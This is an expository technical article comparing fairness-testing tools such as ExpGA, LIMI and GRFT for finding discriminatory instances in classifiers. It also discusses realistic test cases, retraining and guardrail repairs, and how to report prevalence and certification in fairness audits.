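Developers usually report that their own generator is the best. *Latent Imitator* reports that LIMI found 9.42 times as many instances as other tools, at 8.71 times the speed. In Quan and colleagues' tests, LIMI found the fewest instances, though it was faster per instance than ADF, NeuronFair and ExpGA. It found fewer partly because it depends on a generative model that can fail. On some of the models repaired by Faire, LIMI found nothing because it could not construct the approximate decision boundary that it searches along. ExpGA and GRFT also came first in their own developers' studies, so the same caution applies to those results.

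*ChiGA* could help settle the disagreement about ExpGA. Its public code from 2026 includes a version of ExpGA and trained models of several types for Census, German Credit, Bank and COMPAS. ChiGA stops after one hour by default, the same limit that Fan and colleagues used. A tester could run ExpGA on these models and compare its speed with the two published figures. But ChiGA is not yet an independent replication, because its documentation gives no results and its developers have an interest in promoting their own generator.

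The best test would run the original ExpGA code and GRFT on the same computer and models. If the tester logged the time, the number of queries and whether each input was new, a single run of each tool would show how they compare under all three kinds of budget.

### Which comparison to use

For a developer with a fast local copy of a neural network, the most useful measure is instances per second. GRFT has by far the best published figure, but speed depends on the program as well as the method, so a ten-minute trial on the developer's own computer would be better evidence. Quan and colleagues tested only neural networks. For random forests and SVMs, the one-hour results make ExpGA a reasonable first choice, though there is some doubt about forests because Du and Chen found a much smaller advantage there.

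Du and Chen's success rates are more relevant to a tester who has full access to a neural network and wants a high share of the tests to find discrimination. NeuronFair had the highest rates for both sex and race on Adult. It also had the highest rate in every experiment on their two neural networks when Du and Chen paired the generators with CausalFT.

None of the three studies compares the tools by total queries, which is the comparison an outside auditor who pays for each query needs. Du and Chen come closest by fixing the number of inputs, but they don't count the queries a tool makes before it starts testing. Testing 10,000 inputs for sex discrimination takes 20,000 queries, whereas choosing ExpGA's seeds could take the five million estimated earlier. That would make ExpGA one of the most expensive choices, even with the same success rate as ADF.

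For a repaired model, Quan and colleagues' results are the most relevant, and they favour GRFT. ExpGA is worth running as a second tool because it sometimes finds discriminatory instances where gradient-based tools find almost none. If ExpGA finds none, however, that is only weak evidence that none exist, because it also found none in models where GRFT found thousands.

An auditor who only needs to know whether a model discriminates at all can ignore most of these figures. One confirmed instance is enough to show that it does, so the relevant measure is how quickly a generator finds its first one, which none of the three studies reports.

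## Checking that the generated cases are plausible

Some discriminatory instances that a generator finds describe people who could not exist. *Latent Imitator* gives the example of a loan to a ten-year-old. No bank has such a borrower, but every value in the record is valid if the tester's schema allows any age from 0 to 100.

### How a search creates impossible people

Education, marital status, occupation and relationship are neighbouring columns in Census, so ExpGA's crossover can move them together. The table shows two made-up records going through one round, without occupation and the other features.

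| Record | Age | Education | Marital status | Relationship | Sex | What breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent A | 19 | High school | Never married | Own child | Male | Nothing |
| Parent B | 52 | Doctorate | Married | Husband | Male | Nothing |
| A after crossover | 19 | Doctorate | Married | Husband | Male | A doctorate at 19 |
| After mutation | 19 | Doctorate | Never married | Husband | Male | Also a husband who never married |
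| After changing sex | 19 | Doctorate | Never married | Husband | Female | Also a female "husband" |

If the model's decision differs between the last two rows, ExpGA counts a discriminatory instance, although neither row describes a real person. Clipping would not change either row because each value is valid for its column.

The last break doesn't need a genetic algorithm, since changing only the sex of a real husband has the same effect.

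### How LIMI searches among realistic records

Xiao, Liu and colleagues built LIMI, the tool in *Latent Imitator*, to find more realistic instances. It uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers, called a latent vector, into a record. The discriminator is trained to distinguish these records from real ones, and training against it makes the generator's records more realistic. A small change to the latent vector can change several features at once, in combinations that the generator has learned from real data.

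LIMI looks for the model's decision boundary in the space of latent vectors. It

1. draws a million random latent vectors, turns them into records, and gets the model's class and confidence for each,
2. drops the records with a confidence of 0.7 or less and balances the two classes,
3. fits a flat boundary, w·z + b = 0, between the latent vectors of the two classes,
4. moves each latent vector z straight to this boundary, at z₀ = z − w(w·z + b)/|w|²,
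5. adds two more vectors, one on each side of z₀ at a distance of 0.3, and
6. turns these three vectors into records and changes the protected attribute in each, stopping at the first discriminatory instance.

For example, suppose the latent vectors have two numbers each, w is (3, 4) and b is −5. The vector z = (3, 4) gives w·z + b = 20. Dividing by |w|² = 25 gives 0.8, so LIMI subtracts 0.8 × (3, 4) from z and gets (0.6, 0.8), which is on the boundary. The two extra vectors are (0.78, 1.04) and (0.42, 0.56).

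The extra vectors help because the model's real boundary is usually curved, so z₀ may be slightly off it. Adding them doubled the number of instances found on neural networks. The fitted boundary matters even more. In tests on Adult without the extra vectors, Xiao and colleagues replaced the fitted boundary with a random one, and the average number of instances fell from 56,637 to 8,418.

LIMI's last step still changes only the protected attribute. The generator may produce a realistic record of a man listed as "husband", but the record it is compared with is again a woman listed as "husband".

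### How natural the instances are

Xiao and colleagues measured naturalness by comparing each generator's discriminatory instances with the original data. The score gives equal weight to how closely the distributions of individual columns match and how closely the relationships between pairs of columns match. A score of 100% means both match perfectly. The table gives the scores for neural networks, averaged over seven combinations of dataset and protected attribute.

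| Generator | Adult, sex | Average |
|---|---|---|
| LIMI | 81.0% | 81.3% |
| NeuronFair | 63.9% | 69.4% |
| ADF | 63.8% | 69.1% |
| EIDIG | 63.5% | 69.0% |
| Aequitas | 50.5% | 58.3% |
| ExpGA | 41.2% | 55.3% |
| SG | 43.2% | 48.6% |

Xiao and colleagues suspect that crossover and mutation explain ExpGA's low score. Crossover can't be the only cause. It moves values between records without changing how often each value occurs in the population, so crossover alone would leave the column half of the score intact and the total at 50% or more. ExpGA scored 41.2% for sex on Adult, so mutation, selection or the choice of seeds must also have changed how often values occur.

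A low score doesn't prove that the people are impossible. In the toy loan model, all 20 discriminatory profiles are married, compared with half of all profiles. A complete list of these 20 would score only 50% on the marital status column, even if every profile were plausible. The score therefore penalises a generator for finding discrimination that is concentrated in one group. It is also calculated over the whole set of records, so a few impossible people would barely lower it.

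LIMI's advantage probably isn't just an artifact of this score. Xiao and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell the generated records from real ones, and measured the average distance from the generated records to the nearest real record. LIMI did best on both checks, followed by the gradient-based tools and then the other black-box tools.

### When LIMI finds nothing

Quan and colleagues blame an unstable GAN for LIMI's failure on models repaired by Faire. LIMI failed on only two of the five datasets, German Credit and LSAC. It found 12,098 instances in Census, 1,027 in Bank and 10 in COMPAS.

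LIMI also found no discriminatory instances in two other cases: Bank models repaired by multitask learning, another method for reducing a model's reliance on the protected attribute, and the ordinary German Credit model with age protected. GRFT found between 26,902 and 909,300 in each of these four cases, so LIMI's zeros don't show that the models were fair.

The repaired model's outputs may have contributed to this result along with the GAN. The GAN learns from the data and not from the model under test, and LIMI did find instances in the ordinary LSAC model. If the repaired model put nearly all the generated records in one class, for example, LIMI would have had almost no records from the other class to work with. A tester can check for this by counting the records in each class before LIMI fits the boundary.

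The boundary can also fit poorly without failing completely. Xiao and colleagues measured how often LIMI's boundary ranked a random record from one class above a random record from the other, where guessing would score 50%. For neural networks, it scored 86% on Adult but only 68% on German Credit. They attribute the lower score to German Credit's small size.

LIMI can still be useful on repaired models. On the models that Quan and colleagues retrained to ignore the protected attribute, it found an average of 1,425 instances, compared with 979 for ADF, 840 for EIDIG and 620 for ExpGA.

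### Cheaper checks and what they lose

A tester can screen cases without training a GAN, which takes 13 minutes on average for LIMI. The simplest check, used by Du and Chen, restricts each feature to the values or range observed in the training data, so age in Adult has to be between 17 and 90. This excludes the ten-year-old borrower and loses only findings about people outside the observed range, such as 16-year-olds. But it misses all three breaks in the table of Census records.

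Rules between features can catch unrealistic combinations of values. *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), which introduced DICE, warns that unrealistic changes can lead to false positives. It suggests adding rules, such as one that nobody below a certain age is married. *Data Synthesis for Testing Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (2021) describes AITEST, a tool that uses constraints between features to generate realistic records.

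Rules can exclude rare people as well as impossible ones. If a rule sets the minimum age for marriage at 20, the tester will never find discrimination against married 19-year-olds. Du and Chen don't use rules that involve the protected attribute, because such rules can themselves be unfair. Their example is very talented students who graduate from university very young.

A tester can also derive rules from the data, but some of them will be coincidences. In *TabChange*, Dahal and Kacker (2026) used an algorithm to find values that often occur together, then counted how many altered records still satisfied the resulting rules. Every record passed when they changed only race in Adult and COMPAS, but 43% passed when they changed only age in German Credit.

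Age is only weakly related to any other single feature in German Credit, so many of the violated rules may have no real basis. If a rule applies to 20 records and is wrong for 5% of people in general, there is a 36% chance that none of the 20 is an exception and the rule looks perfect. On a dataset of 1,000 records, a strict filter of this kind could discard more than half of the pairs before the tester runs them.

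Another option is to reject any generated record that is too far from the nearest real one. If the tester sets the limit so that 95% of real records pass, the check excludes the most unusual 5%, which FIPSER favours as seeds. The check would also accept a female "husband" if her record differed from a real man's only in sex.

CausalFT has the strictest check, since one member of each pair must come from the test data. At least one of the two people is therefore real, though the other can still be a female "husband". When sex is the protected attribute, the other record is just the real one with its sex changed. Adult has about 13,600 test records, so at most that many pairs can pass, and a tester could check them all with about 27,200 queries and no generator. The requirement excludes every other realistic person who isn't in the test data, though a generator is supposed to find these people.

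Because every check can reject valid findings, it is better to label the cases than to delete them. The tester can then start with those that pass every check and return to the others later.

### Features that carry the protected attribute's influence

Plausibility checks don't address a more basic objection to changing only the protected attribute. A model can pass this test and still discriminate through related features, or proxies.

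*Fairness Invariants* illustrates this with a hiring program that uses only an applicant's college rank (lower is better) and years of experience. The program hires applicants if their rank is 5 or lower, or if their experience minus their rank is above −5. Ethnicity isn't an input, but in the simulated population, people from one ethnic group have 5 added to their college rank.

An applicant from outside this group with a college rank of 16 and 12 years of experience has a difference of −4, so the program hires them. If the same applicant belonged to the group, their rank would be 21 and the difference −9, so the program would reject them. Changing ethnicity alone never changes a decision, but changing college rank along with it changed 2,250 of 30,000 decisions (7.5%).

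Whether those 2,250 cases are unfair depends on whether college rank is a legitimate reason to reject someone. An employer might defend rank as a measure of skill, while a critic might say that using it penalizes applicants who had less access to good colleges.

Xiao and colleagues argue that the protected attributes in their datasets are not significantly correlated with other features, and report an average correlation of 0.09 among the features of Adult. But a low average can include a strong correlation between two features, and they used a rank correlation, which means little for categories with no natural order. Dahal and Kacker used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one feature reveals about another. They measured 0.27 between sex and relationship in Adult, where the maximum for a feature with two values is 0.69. A tester who changes sex in Adult therefore has good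 reason to change relationship too.

### Changing the dependent features too

The causal alternative, testing for counterfactual fairness, also changes the dependent features. Fairness Invariants does this for small programs with known rules. For neural networks, it takes discriminatory instances from existing generators, including ExpGA and LIMI, and notes that nobody can verify the altered records for a black-box model.

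TabChange tries to learn the necessary changes from data. If the protected attribute's mutual information with every other feature is 0.1 or less, TabChange changes only that attribute. Otherwise, it trains one network to compress each record without revealing the protected attribute, and another to rebuild the record with a new value for that attribute. When Dahal and Kacker changed sex in the Adult dataset this way, 99.8% of the altered records satisfied the rules they had derived from the data. Training took 46 minutes.

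TabChange learns associations, which may not be causal. If women in the data tend to work shorter hours, TabChange may also reduce a man's hours when it changes his sex. A different decision could then be due to the hours, and the tester would have to judge whether that change belonged in the comparison. TabChange can also change more than necessary. When it changed age in the Bank dataset, the altered records were further from the originals than those produced by either competing method.

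### What an impossible pair can still reveal

Changing only the protected attribute can also make a model look unfair when it treats people equally. Suppose a model adds 0.5 to the score for being male, 0.5 for "husband" and 1 for "wife", so married men and married women both get 1. If a tester changes a husband's recorded sex but not his relationship, the score drops to 0.5 and the decision may change. Changing "husband" to "wife" as well brings the score back to 1.

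A defender of the simpler test could reply that the impossible pair still shows how the model makes decisions: it adds 0.5 for being male. The "wife" bonus cancels this advantage for married people, but an unmarried man still scores 0.5 more than an otherwise identical woman. A filter that removed every female "husband" would have discarded this clue to real discrimination.

The reply is weaker for models that don't follow one simple formula. Census contains almost no female "husbands", so a neural network trained on it may produce outputs for them that have little to do with how it treats anyone else. The tester can check this by making the same change to plausible records, such as those of unmarried people with similar education and working hours. If some of those decisions also change, the impossible pair has helped the tester find discrimination that could affect real people. If none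 do, the pair is weak evidence that the model would harm anyone.

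## Retraining a model on the instances found

A tester who has found discriminatory instances can use them to repair the model. The usual procedure is to

1. give each generated record a label, which is the decision the model should learn for it,
2. add some of the labelled records to the training data,
3. retrain the model, and
4. test it again.

On tabular data, Fan and colleagues add instances equal to 10% of the original dataset, while *Latent Imitator* uses 30%. Ma and colleagues warn that retraining may not help if the generated records outnumber the original ones.

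### The label is a choice

Retraining requires a correct label for each record, which the flip test does not. A real training record comes with an outcome, such as whether a borrower repaid, but a generated record describes someone who never applied, so nobody knows its correct label.

In the toy loan model, the bank approves 20 married profiles when s = 1 and refuses them when s = 0. If the tester labels both versions "approve" and the model learns this perfectly, the approval rate for s = 0 rises from 43% to 53%, the same as for s = 1. If the tester labels both versions "refuse", the rate for s = 1 falls to 43%. Either choice removes every discriminatory instance, but the right one depends on whether these applicants would repay, which can't be determined from the search.

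Like ADF and EIDIG, Ma and colleagues let several models vote on the label, in their case a logistic regression, a support vector machine, a decision tree and a neural network. Voting can correct a mistake that only one model makes, but all four learn from the same data and can share its bias. If all of them had learned the toy model's bonus, they would vote to approve the s = 1 version of each profile and reject the s = 0 version. A model retrained on these records would then learn to discriminate again.

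Giving both versions the same label prevents this, although the shared label can still be wrong. If a bank used to refuse qualified women, labelling both versions "refuse" extends the mistake to men.

The original training labels may be wrong too. *iFlipper* (Zhang, Tae and colleagues, 2022) changes as few of them as possible while limiting how often similar people have different labels. The smallest set of changes is not always the right one. If a bank wrongly refused nine of ten similar applicants, the labels can be made to match with one change, by refusing the tenth applicant as well, although correcting the mistake would take nine.

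### Retraining on ExpGA's instances

Fan and colleagues retrained their models, then retested 1,000 of the old discriminatory instances and ran ExpGA on the retrained models. The table shows the results for neural networks on tabular data.

| Dataset and attribute | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Old instances still discriminatory | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
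| Census, sex | 84.7% | 84.4% | 0.1% | 28.7% | 11.1% |
| Census, age | 84.7% | 83.3% | 3.9% | 67.8% | 19.9% |
| Census, race | 84.7% | 84.6% | 1.7% | 33.4% | 22.5% |
| German Credit, sex | 74.2% | 74.2% | 2.3% | 23.1% | 14.0% |
| German Credit, age | 74.2% | 75.8% | 7.8% | 73.4% | 53.6% |
| Bank, age | 89.5% | 89.4% | 8.4% | 57.9% | 41.7% |

Fan and colleagues conclude that retraining fixed more than 97% of the old instances, but their figures, including four tests on film reviews, average 96.9%. Accuracy hardly changed on tabular data and fell by up to two percentage points on text.

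New searches of the retrained models were much less encouraging. For sex on Census, only one in 1,000 old instances remained discriminatory, but ExpGA's new search succeeded 11.1% of the time. At the reported 0.37 seconds per instance, it would find about 9,700 more in an hour. The text models improved more, with ExpGA's success rates falling to 1.2% or less. For country on the SST reviews, a search of about three hours found only 18 instances.

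For text, Fan and colleagues kept half of the instances for testing. For tabular data, they don't say whether they excluded the 1,000 test instances from the training data, but exact overlap is probably a minor problem. If they drew both sets at random from the one-hour runs, at most 17% of the test instances would also be in the training data. Near-duplicates of the training records matter more because they make the test too easy. A stricter test would divide the seeds before the search, then use instances from one group for retraining and instances from the other for testing.

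### Why a fresh search is stronger evidence

Retraining can fix every known instance and create new ones elsewhere. Suppose the tester labels all 20 discriminatory profiles in the toy model "approve", and the retrained model adds 1.2 to every married applicant's score while keeping the original bonus for s = 1. The bank now approves both versions of all 20 profiles, so retesting them finds no discrimination.

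But the model still favours s = 1, and the discrimination has moved to married applicants with lower scores. A married profile is now discriminatory if 3e + 2h is between 13 and 18, and 18 profiles meet this condition. The prevalence has fallen only from 10% to 9%. A fresh search could find these profiles because it would look around the new decision boundary.

The I&D study uses the weaker kind of evidence. For each generator, Ma and colleagues retrained one model on instances found from the usual seeds and another on instances found from I&D's seeds. They then tested both models on the combined instances from the two searches. On average, 2,086 instances remained discriminatory with the usual seeds and 1,481 with I&D's, a reduction of 29%. I&D's seeds did better in 26 of 28 comparisons.

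The combined test favours I&D when I&D's search supplies most of the instances. This was a particular problem with Aequitas, where I&D's seeds led to about 97% of the instances. Excluding Aequitas, the average reduction is 25%, so better seeds still seem to help.

The Aequitas result also shows that retraining can leave many instances discriminatory. The model retrained on I&D's instances had apparently been trained on almost the whole test set, yet 1,392 of 3,341 instances (42%) remained discriminatory. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) likewise notes that earlier methods may not ensure fair outputs even for the pairs used in the repair, and proposes using proven bounds on a network's outputs to guide the repair.

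### Repairs that need no generated instances

Quan and colleagues ran GRFT on models repaired in different ways, and the table shows how many discriminatory instances it found in each. "Generated" means retraining on EIDIG's instances, and "flipped" means adding copies of the training records with the protected attribute changed and the label kept the same. The last column gives results for their own method, which changes what the model minimises during training.

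| Dataset | Original model | Generated | Flipped | Fitness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 476,989 | 92,804 | 7,284 | 1,145 |
| Bank | 138,389 | 91,530 | 7,931 | 400 |
| German Credit | 367,765 | 144,650 | 14,773 | 12,471 |
| COMPAS | 372 | 928 | 241 | 31 |
| LSAC | 545,584 | 405,760 | 5,858 | 206 |
| Average | 305,820 | 147,134 | 7,217 | 2,851 |

Retraining on generated instances halved the average number of discriminatory instances but more than doubled the number on COMPAS. Flipping left far fewer on every dataset, even though it needs no search, probably because it gives the model a matched pair for every training record, while a search supplies instances only from the regions it visited. Accuracy was similar for all three repairs, averaging 79.9% with generated instances, 79.1% with flipping and 79.8% with the fitness penalty, compared with 80.4% originally.

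These results suggest repairing the model with flipped records or the fitness penalty and saving the generated instances for testing. Flipping still relies on historical labels, so it can make a model consistent without correcting past mistakes.

The tester should also test the version users will receive. Quan and colleagues reduced the precision of the flipped models' weights, as developers often do to run a model on a phone or other small device. On German Credit, GRFT's average count rose from about 14,800 to 50,100 at the strongest setting. On Census, it rose by only 5%.

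### How the fitness penalty works

Quan and colleagues add GRFT's fitness score, which measures how much the model's output changes with the protected attribute, to the classification loss that ordinary training minimises:

L = L_cls + λ Σ fitness(x)

L_cls is the classification loss, and the sum covers records from the original training data. The weight λ, which is 1 in the experiments, sets how much the fitness matters.

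In the toy model, a married applicant with e = 5, h = 3 and s = 0 has the correct label "refuse". The probability of approval is 0.31, so the classification loss is −ln(0.69) = 0.37. Changing s to 1 raises the probability to 0.60. The fitness, counting only the probability of approval, is therefore 0.29, and the total loss is 0.66. Removing the sex bonus would lower the total to 0.37. The penalty therefore pushes the model's probabilities for the two sexes closer together for this applicant, without requiring a label for the invented applicant with s = 1. It also applies to records that are not yet discriminatory, if changing sex affects their probabilities.

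GRFT found 61% fewer instances on average with the penalty than with flipping, but the reduction was 16% on German Credit and 92% on the other four datasets combined.

### Judging a repair by the score it minimises

GRFT uses the same fitness score to decide where to search, so a repair that lowers fitness could make discriminatory instances harder for it to find without removing them. For example, dividing every score in the toy model by ten leaves all decisions and all 20 discriminatory profiles unchanged, but reduces the highest fitness from 0.29 to 0.03.

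The classification loss penalizes this change because it makes the model less confident in correct answers. GRFT could still work after such a change, since its tournaments depend only on which records score higher. An uneven change is a greater danger if it lowers the score most around the remaining discriminatory instances, because the search would then move away from them.

Quan and colleagues' results with five other generators make this explanation less likely. The table compares the average counts after the two best repairs.

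| Generator | Flipped | Fitness penalty |
|---|---|---|
| ADF | 979 | 386 |
| EIDIG | 840 | 517 |
| NeuronFair | 2,011 | 421 |
| ExpGA | 620 | 209 |
| LIMI | 1,425 | 827 |

LIMI is the most useful check because it searches along a fitted decision boundary instead of following differences in output. Its lower count suggests the penalty removed real discrimination. Census was an exception, as ExpGA found 602 instances there after the fitness repair and 326 after flipping.

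A tester can also check the repair without a search score by changing the protected attribute in real records held out from training and seeing whether the predictions change. This covers fewer possible inputs, but it avoids the risk that the repair has made the search score misleading.

### When a repair breaks the model

A model that gives everyone the same answer has no discriminatory instances. Multitask learning, another repair that Quan and colleagues tested, produced such models on German Credit and COMPAS, so no generator found any discriminatory instances there. Accuracy on COMPAS fell from 65.5% to 53.0%.

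A model can also fail this way and still have high accuracy. In the Bank dataset, about 88% of clients decline the deposit, so a model that always predicts "no" is about 88% accurate. Its F1 score, which combines the share of positive cases it finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right, would be zero.

*Fairness Invariants* reports several such failures. After retraining on instances from Themis, three of eight Bank networks had an accuracy of 88% and an F1 score of 0.00. Another network's accuracy fell from 89% to 15%, and its number of discriminatory instances rose from 3,288 to 3,862. Retraining on ExpGA's instances reduced the count by an average of 21% across 12 Adult networks, but raised it in three of them and left one with an F1 score of 0.00. Retraining may therefore not be safe for another model, even though accuracy stayed stable in Fan and colleagues' experiments.

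### Guardrails around an unchanged model

*Fairness Invariants* proposes leaving the model as it is and withholding decisions in regions where it discriminates. Its tool, Remi,

1. collects discriminatory instances from a generator such as Themis, ExpGA or LIMI,
2. labels each pair "fair" if the two decisions agree and "unfair" if they differ,
3. trains a decision tree to predict these labels from the features, and
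4. turns the tree's unfair regions into rules, and sends any new case that matches a rule to a person for review.

In a simple program that predicts reoffending, one rule (age 20 or under, with at most three prior offences) covered all 206 discriminatory instances. Neural networks are harder to summarise. Remi needed more than 430 rules for each Adult network, with an average of 14 to 19 conditions per rule.

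The paper's main result is that retraining cut neural networks' discriminatory decisions by 40% to 70%. With Themis's instances, the reductions were 42% to 56% on Adult and 61% to 69% on Bank. On Adult, they were larger with instances from ExpGA (71% to 85%) and LIMI (87% to 95%). But these two tools started with many more instances, and about 3,600 to 4,750 remained in every Adult network, whichever tool was used. The higher percentages therefore don't mean that fewer discriminatory decisions remained.

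Guardrails also withhold fair decisions. On one Adult network, Remi withheld 3,062 discriminatory decisions and 1,323 fair ones, so 30% of the decisions sent for review were fair. In the hiring program described earlier, it reduced discriminatory instances from 2,250 to 2 but withheld 2,670 fair decisions.

Part of the problem, as with SG and AFT, is that a tree's boundaries are staircase-shaped. In the toy model, a rule for married applicants with education 4 or 5 and hours from 2 to 6 covers ten profiles, but only six are discriminatory.

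The reductions also resemble Fan and colleagues' tests on old instances, because the paper describes no new search of the guarded models. Its rules can cover only regions that the original search reached. A better test would run a new search with the guardrail in place and count the pairs that still receive different automatic decisions. It should also count pairs where only one version goes to review, since the delay is itself a difference in treatment. A pair can be split this way when changing the protected attribute also changes a feature in the rule, such as college rank. For cases that go to review, the result depends on whether the reviewers are fairer than the model.

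Other guardrails address differences between groups. *Fairness Shields* (2024) describes a monitor that intervenes to keep group bias within a limit over a series of decisions. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (2026) describes one that becomes more likely to intervene as the decisions become less fair. Both monitors take past decisions into account, so the outcome for an applicant can depend on who applied earlier.

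## Reporting the results in a fairness audit

A search produces a list of discriminatory instances, a count and a success rate. Readers of an audit usually want other information, such as how often the model's decision about a real applicant would change if the applicant were of the other sex. Estimating this requires a random sample, so a good audit needs both a search and a random sample, and should report their results separately.

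### What each result supports

One valid pair proves that the model violates the fairness definition. A pair is valid if the two records match in every unprotected feature, the model accepts both as inputs, and each record gets the same decision as before when the tester repeats the queries. Anyone with access to the model can check the finding by running the two records again. The pair doesn't prove that the model breaks the law or has harmed anyone, because it's possible that nobody with either record has ever applied.

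The number of discriminatory instances found depends mostly on the search. In Fan and colleagues' one-hour runs on a single Census network, different generators found between 871 and 141,049. A count of distinct instances is still a lower bound on the number the model has, but usually a very weak one. Adult has 4.81 billion possible inputs, so 100,000 instances are only 0.002% of them.

A success rate measures how well the generator finds discriminatory inputs, and it can be far higher than their prevalence, as the toy loan model showed. The tester can't correct for this afterwards because that would require knowing how likely the search was to pick each input, and a genetic algorithm's choices depend on everything it has found so far.

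### Estimating prevalence with a random sample

To estimate prevalence, the tester chooses a population, draws inputs from it at random and runs the flip test on each. If 100 of 1,000 draws are discriminatory, the estimate is 10% and the 95% interval runs from about 8% to 12%.

If no draw is discriminatory, the tester can still calculate an upper bound on the prevalence of discriminatory inputs. With a prevalence of p, the chance of seeing no hits in n draws is (1 − p)^n. For 3,000 draws, this chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the 95% upper bound is about 0.1%. The bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of draws. In Adult, a bound of 0.1% still allows for up to 4.8 million discriminatory inputs.

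The result applies only to the population the tester sampled. Galhotra and colleagues report that some programs designed to avoid discrimination still discriminated against as much as 98% of one part of the input space. Readers need to know which part to interpret that figure.

For a bank, the most useful population is usually its own applicants. If the bank had 5,000 last year, the tester can check all of them for sex discrimination with 10,000 queries. The result has no sampling error for that year's applicants, but it is an estimate for next year's.

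Themis automates this kind of estimate, and the user chooses the confidence level and margin of error. Estimating a prevalence of 10% to within two percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 865 draws. Themis draws uniformly from all valid inputs, so its estimate describes those inputs and not a bank's customers.

The user can also give Themis a set of test inputs or a profile of how people use the program. Themis then calculates the share of inputs that are discriminatory but gives no confidence level, because it can't determine how representative the inputs are. If the user drew them at random from a real population, the user can add a confidence interval.

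Themis keeps checking its margin as it draws, so it is more likely to stop when the sample happens to contain few hits, which biases the estimate slightly downwards. Fixing the number of draws in advance avoids this bias. When there are no hits, the upper bound above replaces Themis's misleading margin of zero.

Galhotra and colleagues also prove that the gap in approval rates between groups, a measure of group fairness, is a lower bound on prevalence when both are computed over all possible inputs. The bound can fail for real applicants, whose sex may be correlated with other features.

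### Combining the sample with a search

Random sampling is inefficient at finding rare cases, and an evolutionary search can't estimate how common they are. An audit can combine them as follows:

1. State the population, the protected attribute and all of its values that the test will try.
2. Draw a random sample of a fixed size, run the flip test on every draw, and report the rate with its interval.
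3. Use the discriminatory draws as seeds for a genetic algorithm. If there are too few, add existing records in which changing the protected attribute shifts the predicted probability most.
4. Run the search with a fixed budget and list its findings separately, without adding them to the rate.
5. Group the findings into patterns and write each pattern as a rule.
6. Draw a new random sample from the people who match each rule, and measure what share of them is discriminatory.

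The last step is to estimate how much a pattern matters. The rule from the discussion of guardrails, for married applicants with education 4 or 5 and hours from 2 to 6, covers 5% of the toy model's profiles. If 120 of 200 profiles drawn from those that match the rule are discriminatory, the estimated rate is 60%, with an interval from 53% to 67%. Discriminatory profiles that match the rule therefore make up about 3% of all profiles (interval 2.7% to 3.3%). A simple random sample of 200 from all profiles would include only about ten that match the rule, too few for a useful estimate.

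The tester must set the rule before drawing the second sample. Adjusting it afterwards to fit the hits would make the pattern look stronger than it is.

### Grouping the findings into patterns

A list of 100,000 instances is too long to read, and many of them may be near-duplicates. HyFair, which counts the distinct outputs a person gets as their protected attributes vary, can help here. Akash and colleagues call a set of such divergent outputs a discrimination cluster, and HyFair looks for rules that describe where the most severe clusters occur. It

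1. generates 5,000 variations of the people with the highest counts,
2. counts the distinct outputs for each variation,
3. labels the top 5% "high" and the rest "low",
4. trains a decision tree to predict these labels from the unprotected features, and
5. takes each path that leads to "high", samples people who break its conditions, and keeps the path as a rule if their average count is much lower.

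For one network trained on Census data, part of a rule describes people who do not live with a spouse, have a capital gain of at most $11,000, and work between about 39 and 64 hours a week for a private company, the federal government or themselves. A reviewer can discuss a description like this with the model's developers, which is hardly possible with thousands of separate records.

HyFair's rules vary in how much of the input space they cover, and a rule that covers almost nobody is no more general than a single finding. Akash and colleagues compared the rules with LIME-based explanations on 18 networks. The rules covered more of the input space on 14 networks, but no more than LIME's explanations on the other four.

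Akash and colleagues also tested the rules by blocking every input that matched one and searching again. The number of discriminatory instances fell from 2,430 to 103 on one Census network and from 2,988 to 13 on one Bank network, so the rules covered most of what the search could find on these two networks. But on another Census network, the number rose from 1,927 to 2,316, although the highest count of distinct outputs fell from 20 to about 18. The rules are designed to describe the most severe cases, so they can miss many milder ones.

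It also helps to report the direction of each pattern, meaning which protected value gets the better decision. In the toy model, every discriminatory profile favours s = 1. In the earlier version with opposite biases for married and unmarried applicants, half favour s = 0, and a list without directions would not show this.

### What a failed search leaves open

If a search finds nothing, the tester can report only that one generator, with a given budget and set of seeds, found no discriminatory instance. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (Huang, Hong and Yu, 2025) gives several examples of what such a result can miss.

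They first estimated the rate of age discrimination in eight networks trained on Bank by sampling 100 records in each of 100 rounds. They found no discriminatory records for four of the networks, but a more systematic search then found at least one for each of the four.

With no discriminatory instances found in 10,000 draws, the upper bound on their rate is about 0.03%, so these results could mean that such instances are rare. But on one of the four networks, the second search found one after trying only 13 records. This is likely because the sampling tried one random alternative age for each record, while the search could look for an age that changed the decision. The bound applies only to the values tried, so a sample should try every value of the protected attribute.

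The systematic search can also miss discrimination. On one German Credit network, it tried 1,500 records without finding any sex discrimination, but another tool, Fairify, found an instance. Huang and colleagues then ran a stronger version of their own search, which could change age as well as sex, and it also found nothing. A tester with only these two searches might have concluded that the network was fair.

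The same caution applies to repaired models. Retraining with ADF or EIDIG lowered one network's sampled discrimination rate from 9.3% to between 1.0% and 2.6%, but the search still found a discriminatory instance in every retrained version.

### What certification adds

A certificate is a proof that no discriminatory instance exists. Producing one requires a constraint solver and white-box access, unless the input space is small enough to test completely.

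PyFair, the stronger search by Huang and colleagues, joins two copies of a network. Both copies receive the same unprotected features but different values for the protected attributes, and the combined network outputs 1 if their predicted classes differ. PyFair runs the combined network on an actual input and records the conditions that determined which neurons were active. It then reverses some of these conditions and uses a solver to find an input that follows a new path. SG also reverses conditions, but it takes them from an imitation of the network, while PyFair takes them from the network itself.

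If PyFair finds an input that gives an output of 1, that input is a discriminatory instance. If it works through every possible path without finding one, it has proved that there are none. Huang and colleagues report a run as inconclusive if it reaches its time limit first.

The number of paths limits this approach. Each neuron can be active or inactive, so 20 neurons allow up to about a million combinations and 300 allow up to about 10^90, although many of these are impossible in practice. Huang and colleagues tested PyFair on five networks in which they had set every weight leading from age to zero. Age couldn't affect the decision in any of them, as anyone who could read the weights would have seen, but PyFair proved only two of them fair within 30 minutes. One proof took 40 seconds and the other finished two seconds before the limit.

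HyFair also compares two copies of a network, but its solver looks for the largest possible difference between their outputs. If that difference is at most 0.05, HyFair certifies the network. Akash and colleagues applied it to 20 networks with 10 to 318 neurons.

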